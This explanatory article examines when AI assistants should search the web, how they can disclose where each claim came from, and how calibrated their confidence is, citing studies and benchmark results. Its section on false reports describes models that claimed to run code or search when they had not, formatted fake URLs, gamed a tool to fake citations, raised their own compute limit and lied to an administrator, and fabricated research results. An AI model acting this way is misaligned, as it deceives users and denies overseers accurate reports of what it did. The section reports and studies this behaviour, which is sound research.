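An obvious remedy for excessive searching is to penalize each search. Lin and colleagues tested a reward of 1 − 0.05n for a right answer, where n is the number of searches, and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is small enough that a single search should still increase the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 53%. Yet on Qwen2.5-3B, the average number of searches per question fell from 1.64 to 0.77, and accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.2%.

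Those figures imply an average reward on the test questions of roughly 0.35 for constant searching and 0.32 for the model trained with a penalty for searching. The second model therefore did worse even on the measure meant to favour it. It seems to have learned to avoid searching in general, even on questions where a search would have increased its reward.

AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues' method, trains the model separately to answer questions and to decide whether to search. In the first stage, the model practises each question under two sets of instructions, one telling it to use only its memory and the other allowing it to search. In both cases, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, with no penalty for searching.

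In the second stage, the researchers have the trained model answer each training question from memory, usually several times. They label the question "yes" if at least half of the answers are right and "no" otherwise. The model then learns to predict this label. It writes out its reasoning, decides whether memory is enough, and earns a reward of 1 if its decision matches the label. In use, the model first makes this decision, then answers under the matching instructions.

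The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over seven test sets. The last column shows how often memory was good enough when the model relied on it.

| Training | Right answers | Searches per question | Memory right when relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 1.64 | almost never relied on |
| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 0.77 | 36.1% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 45.1% |
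| AdaSearch, "yes" only at 90% right | 36.8% | 1.21 | 55.9% |

AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and answered about 20% faster, but its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake matters. At the price of $5 per 1,000 searches that Lin and colleagues use, AdaSearch saves $2.80 in search fees on 1,000 questions and gives about 21 more wrong answers, a saving of 13 cents per extra mistake. Including the cost of reading the results would raise this figure, perhaps several times over, but it would still be too small to justify the extra mistakes for most questions that people bother to ask.

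The last column is more worrying because it shows that when the AdaSearch model chose to rely on its memory, it was wrong more than half the time. A model with three billion parameters doesn't remember much, and a large one would presumably do better on both counts. Still, Lin and colleagues present the method partly as a way to make models aware of what they know, and the results fell well short of that aim. Five months later, *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still described search agents that fail to recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

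AdaSearch also decides whether to search only once, before it starts. When a question needs facts from several pages, an assistant has to decide again after every search, and each time another search is less likely to be needed. Zhang et al. (2026) charted accuracy on HotpotQA, a test made of such questions, against the number of reasoning turns allowed. Extra turns brought diminishing gains for both Search-R1 and a system built on GPT-4o.

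### Running each question with and without search

AdaSearch's labels record only whether the model can answer a question from memory, not whether a search would improve the answer. A question that neither memory nor search can answer is therefore still labeled for search.

Kim (2026), in *When Should LLMs Search?*, measured both. He had a model answer each question once without searching and once with a search forced on it, and a judge marked each answer as a success or a failure. Searching is the right choice only if it turns a failure into a success:

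| | Succeeds with search | Fails with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without search** | Don't search | Don't search |
| **Fails without search** | Search | Unsolved |

Kim illustrates this with two questions. One asks for the occupation of Lothrop Stoddard, an American author whom few people now read. The model answers incorrectly from memory, but a search finds that he was a writer and journalist, so the question is labeled "search".

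The other question asks for the capital of Georgia. Without searching, the model asks whether the user means the country or the state. When it has to search, it finds pages about one of them and answers Tbilisi or Atlanta without checking which the user meant. The judge counts only the clarifying question as a success, so the label is "don't search".

A popularity threshold would probably handle the Stoddard question correctly. The question about Georgia's capital is harder for the other methods because the assistant can recall both capitals, but the question is ambiguous. An exact-match reward makes it harder still because it gives the assistant no credit for asking which Georgia the user means. Kim's comparison can handle such cases because it defines success separately for each kind of task.

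He then trained two small models on the labels, first to imitate the right choices and then to learn from comparisons that favoured the right choice over the wrong one. He scored them by macro-F1. The F1 score for searching combines the share of the model's searches that were needed with the share of needed searches that it made. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for not searching, so a model can't do well by always picking the more common action.

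Google's Gemma E2B improved from 0.71 to 0.82 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B from 0.71 to 0.84. Gemma mainly learned to stop searching needlessly, while Qwen also learned to make necessary searches it had been skipping. Because models with nearly the same starting score needed different corrections, a single written instruction to search more, or to search less, may not suit every model.

These scores exclude the unsolved questions, which neither run answered correctly. Kim attributes these failures to several causes, including the model's ability, the number of searches allowed and how well the model uses what it finds. In practice an assistant also faces such questions, and it has to choose whether to search without knowing that it will fail either way.

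Labels based on one run with search and one without also depend partly on luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly whether or not it searches. Searching makes no difference, but in one pair of runs out of four, the model will fail without search and succeed with it, and the question will get the label "search". Repeating the runs would reduce this error but multiply the compute required.

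The labels also go out of date. They describe one model with one search engine, and a question labelled "don't search" in July can need a search by December because the fact has changed. A developer would have to keep making new labels or add a rule for current facts, as with TARG.

### Answers without a source to check

Critics of selective searching object that nearly all of these methods reward a right answer but give no weight to a source the reader can check. Search-R1's reward, AdaSearch's labels and Kim's comparison all in effect set V to zero. OpenAI's ranking does the same, because it gives the top rank to a confident right answer whether it comes from memory or has a link. Self-RAG is the main exception, since it uses special tokens to mark whether a passage supports the text.

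Researchers can check each answer against a reference answer, but a reader usually has only the link, if there is one. When a model that searches selectively overrates its memory, it skips the search, so its most confident mistakes come without a link. In the AdaSearch results, more than half the answers the model chose to give from memory were wrong.

Supporters have a good reply where V is small, as it is for famous dates. They can also argue that V doesn't have to be zero. In Kim's method, a developer could have the judge count an answer as a success only if it is right and a retrieved page supports it, at least for questions about medicine or law. This would change many labels from "don't search" to "search" without changing the rest of the method. The stricter AdaSearch setting is a crude step in this direction. It searches more often, relies on memory only when memory has done very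 well, and gets slightly more answers right.

That would reduce the savings. If readers want a source for most factual questions, a selective assistant with a realistic V will search on most of them, and the two views will differ mainly on famous facts and questions that no search can answer.

Instead of searching, the assistant can tell the reader when it is relying on memory, which takes less time. In one of the answers that OpenAI accepts for the MD5 of "hello", the assistant recommends a dedicated tool but says that it recalls this string, which is widespread on the web. The reader learns where the answer came from, why it is probably right and how to check it.

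OpenAI finds minor issues with a shorter version that begins "If I remember correctly", presumably because it expresses doubt about something the model knows well. So an assistant can say that an answer comes from memory without sounding unsure of it. But a model that is confidently wrong could present its answer the same way, so the reader would still have to check it.

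## The case for stating the origin of each claim

On a third view, an assistant's search policy matters less than whether it tells the reader truthfully where each claim came from. An assistant will use both memory and web pages whether it searches often or rarely. OpenAI's Model Spec includes part of this view, as a duty to be forthright about what the assistant has done.

Supporters argue that memory and search go wrong in different ways, so readers have to check them differently. If readers know where a date came from, they can look it up when it came from memory or open the page it was taken from. Readers who don't know the origin of any claim have to check everything themselves or trust the whole answer.

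### Two meanings of a citation

A citation can mean that a source supports a claim or that the assistant got the claim from that source. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A supported citation is corroborative, and a faithful citation is also contributive.

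A source can corroborate a claim by containing the same words, paraphrasing it or implying it. None of this depends on the model, so the same pages would support the same sentence if another model had written it.

Contribution does depend on the model, and Worledge and colleagues define it by what would have happened without the source. Let D be the training data and s one document in it. Train one model on all of D and another on D without s, then ask both the same question. In one version of the definition,

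contribution of s = 1 if the second model's answer no longer backs the claim, and 0 if it still does

Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if the model would have given a less precise one without it, such as "at least 3,000 kilometres". If the model would have answered 3,475,000 metres without it, the document did not contribute, because that is the same distance.

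This definition implies that no single page contributed to a model's knowledge of a famous fact such as the moon's diameter. A great many pages give the figure, and a model trained without any one of them would almost certainly still know it, even though the model learned the fact from them together. Worledge and colleagues suggest that researchers could study the influence of groups of documents instead. When a user asks an assistant which page it learned a fact from, there is often no such page, and "from memory" may be the most exact truthful answer.

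A retrieved page's influence on an answer is much easier to test than a training document's. Retraining a large model to measure one document's influence costs far too much, but a researcher can remove a retrieved page from the context and ask the question again. Some tests of faithful citation work this way.

Some tasks need both kinds of attribution. A lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract needs sources showing that the contract complies with local law, and those sources can be newer than the model. The lawyer may also want to know whether the model borrowed clauses from contracts written for another state, which can't be determined from the local housing code.

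An assistant confuses readers when it presents corroboration as the origin of a claim. RARR, a research system that Worledge and colleagues review, writes an answer from memory, searches for relevant passages and then revises the parts that disagree. Google's Gemini app has a "double-check" feature that shows search results similar to parts of a finished answer. Both are useful checks, and a reader who asks Gemini to double-check an answer knows that the search came afterwards. Presenting the same links as ordinary citations would be post-rationalisation, which means writing a claim first and then attaching a source that seems to agree with it.

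### What each form of disclosure tells the reader

Links are only one way to tell readers where an answer came from.

| Form of disclosure | What it tells the reader | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inline citation | Which page should back the claim | The model may have remembered the claim and found the page afterwards |
| Quotation that software copies from the page | The exact words of the source | The words are real but may back only part of the claim |
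| Visible log of searches | What the assistant looked up and opened | The answer may not rely on the pages it opened |
| "From memory, not checked" | No page stands behind the claim | The label is the same for a famous date and a shaky guess |
| Stated knowledge cutoff | How recent the model's memory could be | It doesn't show which claims have changed, and the stated date may be wrong |
| Words of confidence | How likely the claim is to be right, in the model's estimate | "Certainly" can sound as if somebody checked |

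The model writes its own statements of confidence and usually its own "from memory" labels, so they are only as reliable as the model. Software can instead copy a quotation directly from the page, which prevents the model from inventing it. The quotation may still not support the claim, as in the Claude Shannon example, where it ended before any mention of his birthplace.

Software can also produce the search log. In OpenAI's design, a conversation is a list of messages, and each has a role that shows whether it came from the user, the assistant or a tool such as a browser. The application sets the role, so the model can't label its own text as a search result. But users see messages to and from tools only in some cases. If a company always showed them, readers would have a record of searches that the model can't fabricate.

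Even an accurate log could list a page that is no longer in the model's context. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software cuts part of it, with priority given to keeping the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know what remains.

### One answer under three policies

Suppose a reader asks who the Pope is and how cardinals choose one. The assistant searches once, reads a news report on the latest election and writes an answer with five claims, two from the report and three from memory. The last claim is wrong. It says that no more than 120 cardinals can vote, a limit from church law that many older pages give, but 133 voted in 2025.

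| Claim | Origin | Link searched claims | Link every claim | Link or label every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pope is Leo XIV | Search | Link | Link | Link |
| Cardinals elected him on May 8, 2025 | Search | Link | Link | Link |
| Francis became Pope in 2013 | Memory | Nothing | Link found afterwards | "From memory" |
| Winning takes a two-thirds majority | Memory | Nothing | Link found afterwards | "From memory" |
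| No more than 120 cardinals take part | Memory | Nothing | Link to an old explainer | "From memory" |

If the assistant links only the claims it searched for, the links are accurate, but the reader has to guess why the other claims have no links. They might be common knowledge or come from the same news report as the linked claims.

Linking every claim is the most misleading option, even though it looks the most thorough. All five links could lead to pages that back the claims, so the answer would score 100% on a test of whether its citations support its claims. But only two of the five claims came from the linked pages, so provenance honesty, the share of claims whose origin an answer presents truthfully, is 40%. The links also make the wrong claim look as well sourced as the Pope's name.

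With links and labels, provenance honesty is 100%. The answer still contains the wrong claim, which has the same label as the correct claim about the two-thirds rule. But a reader who cares about the number of voters can see that the assistant hasn't checked it. Labeling the claim doesn't correct it, though. Under the policy of linking everything, the extra searches might have turned up a report that 133 cardinals voted, and the assistant could then have corrected its answer.

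### Matching an answer to training text

Labeling a claim "from memory" does not show readers what the model read in training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that recovers some of this information for the OLMo models, whose training data is published by their developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For one of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

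OLMoTrace looks for stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. For speed, it uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows. The index is like a dictionary in which every word of every document starts an entry. The software finds where a piece of the answer would fall in this index. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening stretch with that piece, so a single lookup is enough. The software repeats this from each position in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

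Many of these matches are common phrases, so the tool scores each match by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. It keeps the matches with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or unusual. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' test, it keeps 23 matches. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely they fit the question and the whole answer. The main steps took about four and a half seconds on average.

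In one example, an OLMo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and showed ten training documents that contained it. The reader could open one and often follow a link to the original web page.

A match doesn't show that any of the ten documents caused the answer. If the phrase appears in more than ten, the tool picks ten at random, and a model trained without any one of them would probably have written the same thing. The model may also have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, which the tool can't find. A popular myth can also match training text just as well as a fact. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it, so a match is neither a contributive nor a corroborative citation.

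*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the tool less carefully, presenting its results as "attribution of memorised content". In the survey's example, an answer about Celine Dion yields several separate matches, including "Her career took off when she won the 1988". That fragment doesn't include what she won, so a document could match it without supporting the claim.

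A missing match proves little either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces that many documents share. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Paraphrased prose presumably causes the same problem.

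Other researchers look for causes directly. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test of "fact tracing", in which researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts it can state only afterwards. A tracing method then has to find the abstracts that taught the model those facts. But the test counts an abstract as correct if it expresses the same fact, so it uses corroboration as a proxy for cause.

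For now, OLMoTrace's main limitation is that it requires access to a model's training data. Any company could run such a tool on its own data, but outsiders can't when the data is secret.

### False reports of searching, reading and running

A false statement about where a claim came from is worse than none, and models have repeatedly claimed to do things they had not done. In April 2025 the research nonprofit Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, the model often made up more details to defend them.

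Simple confusion can't explain some of these reports. Futurism quoted the written reasoning of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, as it prepared a list of references: "Remember, the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones." Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of a program and told it to carry out every step exactly. They report that models often falsely claim success when a request is beyond their abilities, and that their reasoning frequently shows that the deception is intentional.

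OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives rates. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or what the model did.

| Situation | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|
| The browsing tool is broken | 61% | 11% |
| The question is about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |
| A coding task has an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Conversations representative of real use | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

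OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure in situations much like the first three, which probably explains why the rates fell furthest there. In realistic conversations, the rate fell by a little more than half. The 2.1% covers many kinds of deception, some of them minor, so false reports of searching must be rarer than that. The figure comes from an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. In a validation test, about a fifth of the monitor's flags were wrong, and it missed about a sixth of the real cases.

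GPT-5 was more deceptive than o3 in one category, in which it sometimes decided not to cite sources even though its instructions required them. OpenAI found that in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite. When a model must cite a source for every answer but has only its memory to go on, it can't comply honestly unless its instructions also let it write "from memory".

A bug in the training of the next model, GPT-5.1, rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use the tool as a calculator and then behave as if it had searched, which OpenAI researchers call "calculator hacking". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists this among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

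In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do this. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted how often the problem appeared. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real settings.

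The habit also shows that a search log has to include what the model typed. Readers who saw the sum in the log would have known that their impression was false, while an entry that said only "used the web" would have supported it.

AI models have also given false reports about work other than searching. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a test by the evaluator Apollo Research in which an agent raised its own computing limit from 100 credits to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly pushed the model towards a goal, so the test shows that a model can do this, but not how often it would. More recently, R&D World quoted OpenAI's admission in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model had at times been caught "fabricating research results".

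### Clutter, mixed origins and self-knowledge

The assistant can label several claims at once, which limits the clutter that critics object to. A label on every sentence would be tiresome, and readers might stop noticing the ones that matter. In the Pope example, the assistant could instead end with "The points about Francis and the voting rules are from memory." An app could also explain once that claims without links come from memory, though readers who missed the explanation would have to guess.

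A more serious difficulty is that many sentences mix searched and remembered facts. "Leo XIV succeeded Francis, who became Pope in 2013" might take the succession from a search and the date from memory. Worledge and colleagues allow for this by letting a citation attach to any stretch of text, down to part of a sentence. Designers then have to trade precision against the clutter of extra labels. Even labels on single clauses can't show how memory affects the way a model words a query and interprets a page.

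An easier rule is for the assistant to say whether any page it retrieved supports the claim. Another program can check this by comparing the claim with the pages, without knowing how the model arrived at it. The reader learns less about the claim's origin but still finds out which parts of the answer have a source to check.

Search records partly answer the objection that a model may be unable to report its own sources. A model usually can't name the training document behind a remembered fact, but software already records whether the model searched, what the query was and which pages came back. If there was no search and the user supplied no documents, an app can label the whole answer "from memory" without relying on the model to identify its sources.

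When a model has read a page that states something it also remembers, it remains uncertain which of the two its claim came from, and the model's own account may be wrong. This matters little to a reader who only wants to verify the claim, since the page supports it either way. It matters more to a publisher who wants credit for the work, or to a reader who assumes the assistant weighed the sources it lists before reaching its conclusion.

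## Whether models know when their memory is reliable

A model that searches only when its memory is likely to fail needs to be unsure in those cases. Models' confidence is reliable enough to be useful for facts that don't change. But models differ widely in how often they decline to answer when they should, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether a fact has changed since training.

### Measuring calibration

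A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |a_b − c_b|

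Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, a_b is the share of those in group b that are right, and c_b is the group's average confidence. The table applies the formula to 20 invented answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
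| 0.40 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.050 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.15. The model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, and these errors don't cancel out because the formula uses their absolute values.

A low ECE isn't enough for deciding when to search. This model got 14 of the 20 answers right, so if it had reported 70% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but those scores wouldn't have helped choose which questions to look up.

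A second measure, AUROC, captures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores 0.62, and the model that always reports 70% confidence scores 0.5.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer, as TARG does with a short draft. This takes little compute, but each probability is for a particular wording rather than for the fact it expresses. A model may put nearly all its probability on one birth date for Claude Shannon and still split that probability between "April 30, 1916" and "30 April 1916".

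Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers give the same date, the confidence is 70%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, which showed that it was guessing. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain, and ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

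The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for a percentage. Anyone can do this with any assistant, but the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that such figures may reflect learned rhetoric, and that readers may trust a precise number too much.

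Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models judge whether their own proposed answers were true, and trained them to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there.

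The later training that turns a model into an assistant can make its calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues' explanation that imitating examples tends to keep a model calibrated, while training it to earn rewards tends to make it overconfident.

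Recent tests of stated confidence are mostly discouraging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers from the assistant with their confidence in answers from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the user had given them but as high as 60% when the assistant had. Models were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

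Models seem to misjudge what they know partly because they are more confident about famous subjects. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with how famous the subject was and whether the model had known the particular fact. GPT-4o's confidence correlated at 0.31 with fame but only 0.21 with knowledge. For Claude, both correlations were about 0.39. Among obscure subjects, confidence rose slightly when the model knew the fact, but this explained only about 2% of the variation.

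Developers can partly correct a model's confidence figures without changing the model. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that even among wrong answers, models were more confident in the more popular ones. Adjusting the confidence figures for popularity cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.356 to 0.050 across six models and three sets of questions. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25%.

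The kind of question also matters. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six leading models guessed the age of a text's author, and for five of them stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. Models may have better evidence about their accuracy when the task is to recall a fact. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that, on TriviaQA, confidence stated before answering was about as well calibrated as confidence stated afterwards. An assistant could therefore decide whether to search without first writing an answer.

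### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace wrong answers to both stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge body of text that includes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after this stage will be at least roughly the share of them that appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

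The proof assumes a limited form of calibration, in which the model's probabilities roughly match how often different kinds of text occur. A calibrated model that doesn't know a birthday spreads its probability over many plausible dates and then writes one of them. So good calibration doesn't by itself prevent wrong answers. The model also has to decline when no answer has much probability. A simple program could avoid these errors completely by answering only the questions on a fixed list and writing "I don't know" to the rest.

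The second stage of training could teach models to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by declining. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A company that wants high scores therefore has a reason to train its models to guess.

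They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.)

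Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40. If it answers all 100, it will average 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones. If it declines the 40 hard questions, it will average 54 right and 6 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it declines the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 54 |
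| 1 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | −36 | 36 |
| 9 | −240 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the guessing model scores 12 points higher. Even the smallest penalty in the table reverses the order. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests that companies compete on, because a few specialised tests of hallucination (plausible but false statements) would not outweigh all the others. They also want each question to include the threshold, so that the same model can answer cautiously or boldly as required.

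The argument shows that companies have an incentive to produce models that guess, but not how much of the guessing this incentive explains. A company can reward caution in its own training regardless of how public tests are scored. Scores from the past year suggest that some companies have done so.

### How often current models guess

Tests of factual recall differ in how much they discourage guessing. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up version of an OpenAI test of short factual questions. Its main score, F1, combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. With c right answers from k attempts at n questions, that comes to

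F1 = 2c / (n + k)

A model that attempts all 100 questions and gets 50 right has an F1 score of 50%. One that attempts 60 and gets 45 right scores 56%, despite having fewer right answers. The penalty for wrong answers is mild, though, because a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The second model would therefore gain from guessing whenever its chance of being right was above 28%.

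Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the test in 2025. Models that could use tools answered nearly every question correctly, so when a model can't recall a fact on this test, it can usually find it by searching.

Google's FACTS suite also includes a test of memory. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the test has 2,104 questions on topics that users look up and Wikipedia covers, and its designers chose questions that were hard for several open models. Half of the questions are private, which makes it harder for a company to train on the answers.

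*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest penalty for guessing. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no tools and is told to answer only if confident. Its score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

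The test also reports a "hallucination rate", a name that can mislead. It is not the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The table combines the 2025 results with October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis publishes some of these percentages, and the others are calculated from those. They may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

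| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

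The best models have improved a great deal. In 2025 only three models got more questions right than wrong, and the top score was 4.8. By October 2026 the top score was 54, even though the new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.

Of the two newest models in the table, Fable 5.1 got about 9 more questions right per hundred than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about 17 more wrong. If each model searched only when it would otherwise decline or give a partly right answer, Gemini would search on 37% of these questions and answer 5% wrong from memory, while Fable would search on only 10% and answer 22% wrong. A real assistant might behave differently once it had a search tool, and search results can also make a model less willing to decline. Still, Gemini's behaviour is much better suited to selective searching on hard questions like these, even though it gets fewer of them right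 from memory.

Artificial Analysis lists an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, for another version of Gemini 4, called Argon. But readers can't judge that figure without knowing the model's accuracy. Before the October update, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined to answer nearly all the other questions.

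Anthropic's own tests show that newer models don't always guess less. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, equivalent to 57 on the scale above. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The two models' net scores were too close to show which did better.

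Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In those cases, the model had some sign that its memory was unreliable but didn't pass it on to the reader.

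### Training a model to report its doubts

If rewards can make models overconfident, different rewards might correct them. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which calls the method RLCR. The model gives both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade rain forecasts. With this term, the model's expected reward is highest when the confidence it reports equals its chance of being right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model reports a confidence of 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.6 · 0.01 + 0.4 · 0.81 = 0.33, for an expected reward of 0.27. If it reports 0.6, the expected penalty falls to 0.24 and the expected reward rises to 0.36.

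The model can't do better by choosing a bad answer and admitting that it is bad, because when its confidence is honest, its expected reward is p², which rises with p, the chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 after training with an ordinary reward for right answers and 0.03 after training with RLCR, which also rewards calibrated confidence. Accuracy was about the same. The questions came with passages to read, some of which lacked the necessary facts, so this was not a test of memory alone. Calibration improved less on unfamiliar kinds of question.

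TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the model to decline instead of giving a number. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which is better than declining only if p is above one half. Wei and colleagues reported that, across four sets of questions, this reward reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with one that treated declining and being wrong alike.

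RLCR's confidence figure is more useful to an assistant that can search than the single cutoff of 50% that a model learns from TruthRL's reward. With a confidence figure, the assistant can search more readily when more is at stake. The figure's usefulness depends on how well calibrated it is on the questions people actually ask, and neither result establishes that calibration for a large commercial assistant.

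### The choice to search as a sign of confidence

A model's decision to search can also indicate how confident it is. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems and let it search a collection of mathematical texts whenever it needed a formula, a definition or a similar problem. Of the 500 problems in MATH-500, it searched on 14% of the easiest and 60% of the hardest.

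The model got 63.7% right when it chose not to search. The same model got 44.2% right when it worked through the problems step by step without a search tool. Shakya and colleagues conclude that the decision not to search is a reliable sign that the model is confident and correct.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the 44.2% covers all 500 problems and the model mostly skipped searching on the easier ones. The paper's other figures show that on the problems where the model searched, it gained 25 right answers and lost 25 compared with working without the tool, so its accuracy was about 30% either way. Without the tool, it therefore got about 53% of the remaining problems right, which makes the gap on those problems about 10 points, not 19.5. Searching can't have caused that gap, since the model didn't search on those problems, but the different instructions may have.

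The gap between 53% and 30% is better evidence that the model could tell when it was likely to fail. It is only a rough guide, since the model without the tool still failed on nearly half of the problems it would later choose not to look up. The study also covers only one small model, and it concerns missing steps in proofs, which are different from missing facts.

### Facts that have changed since training

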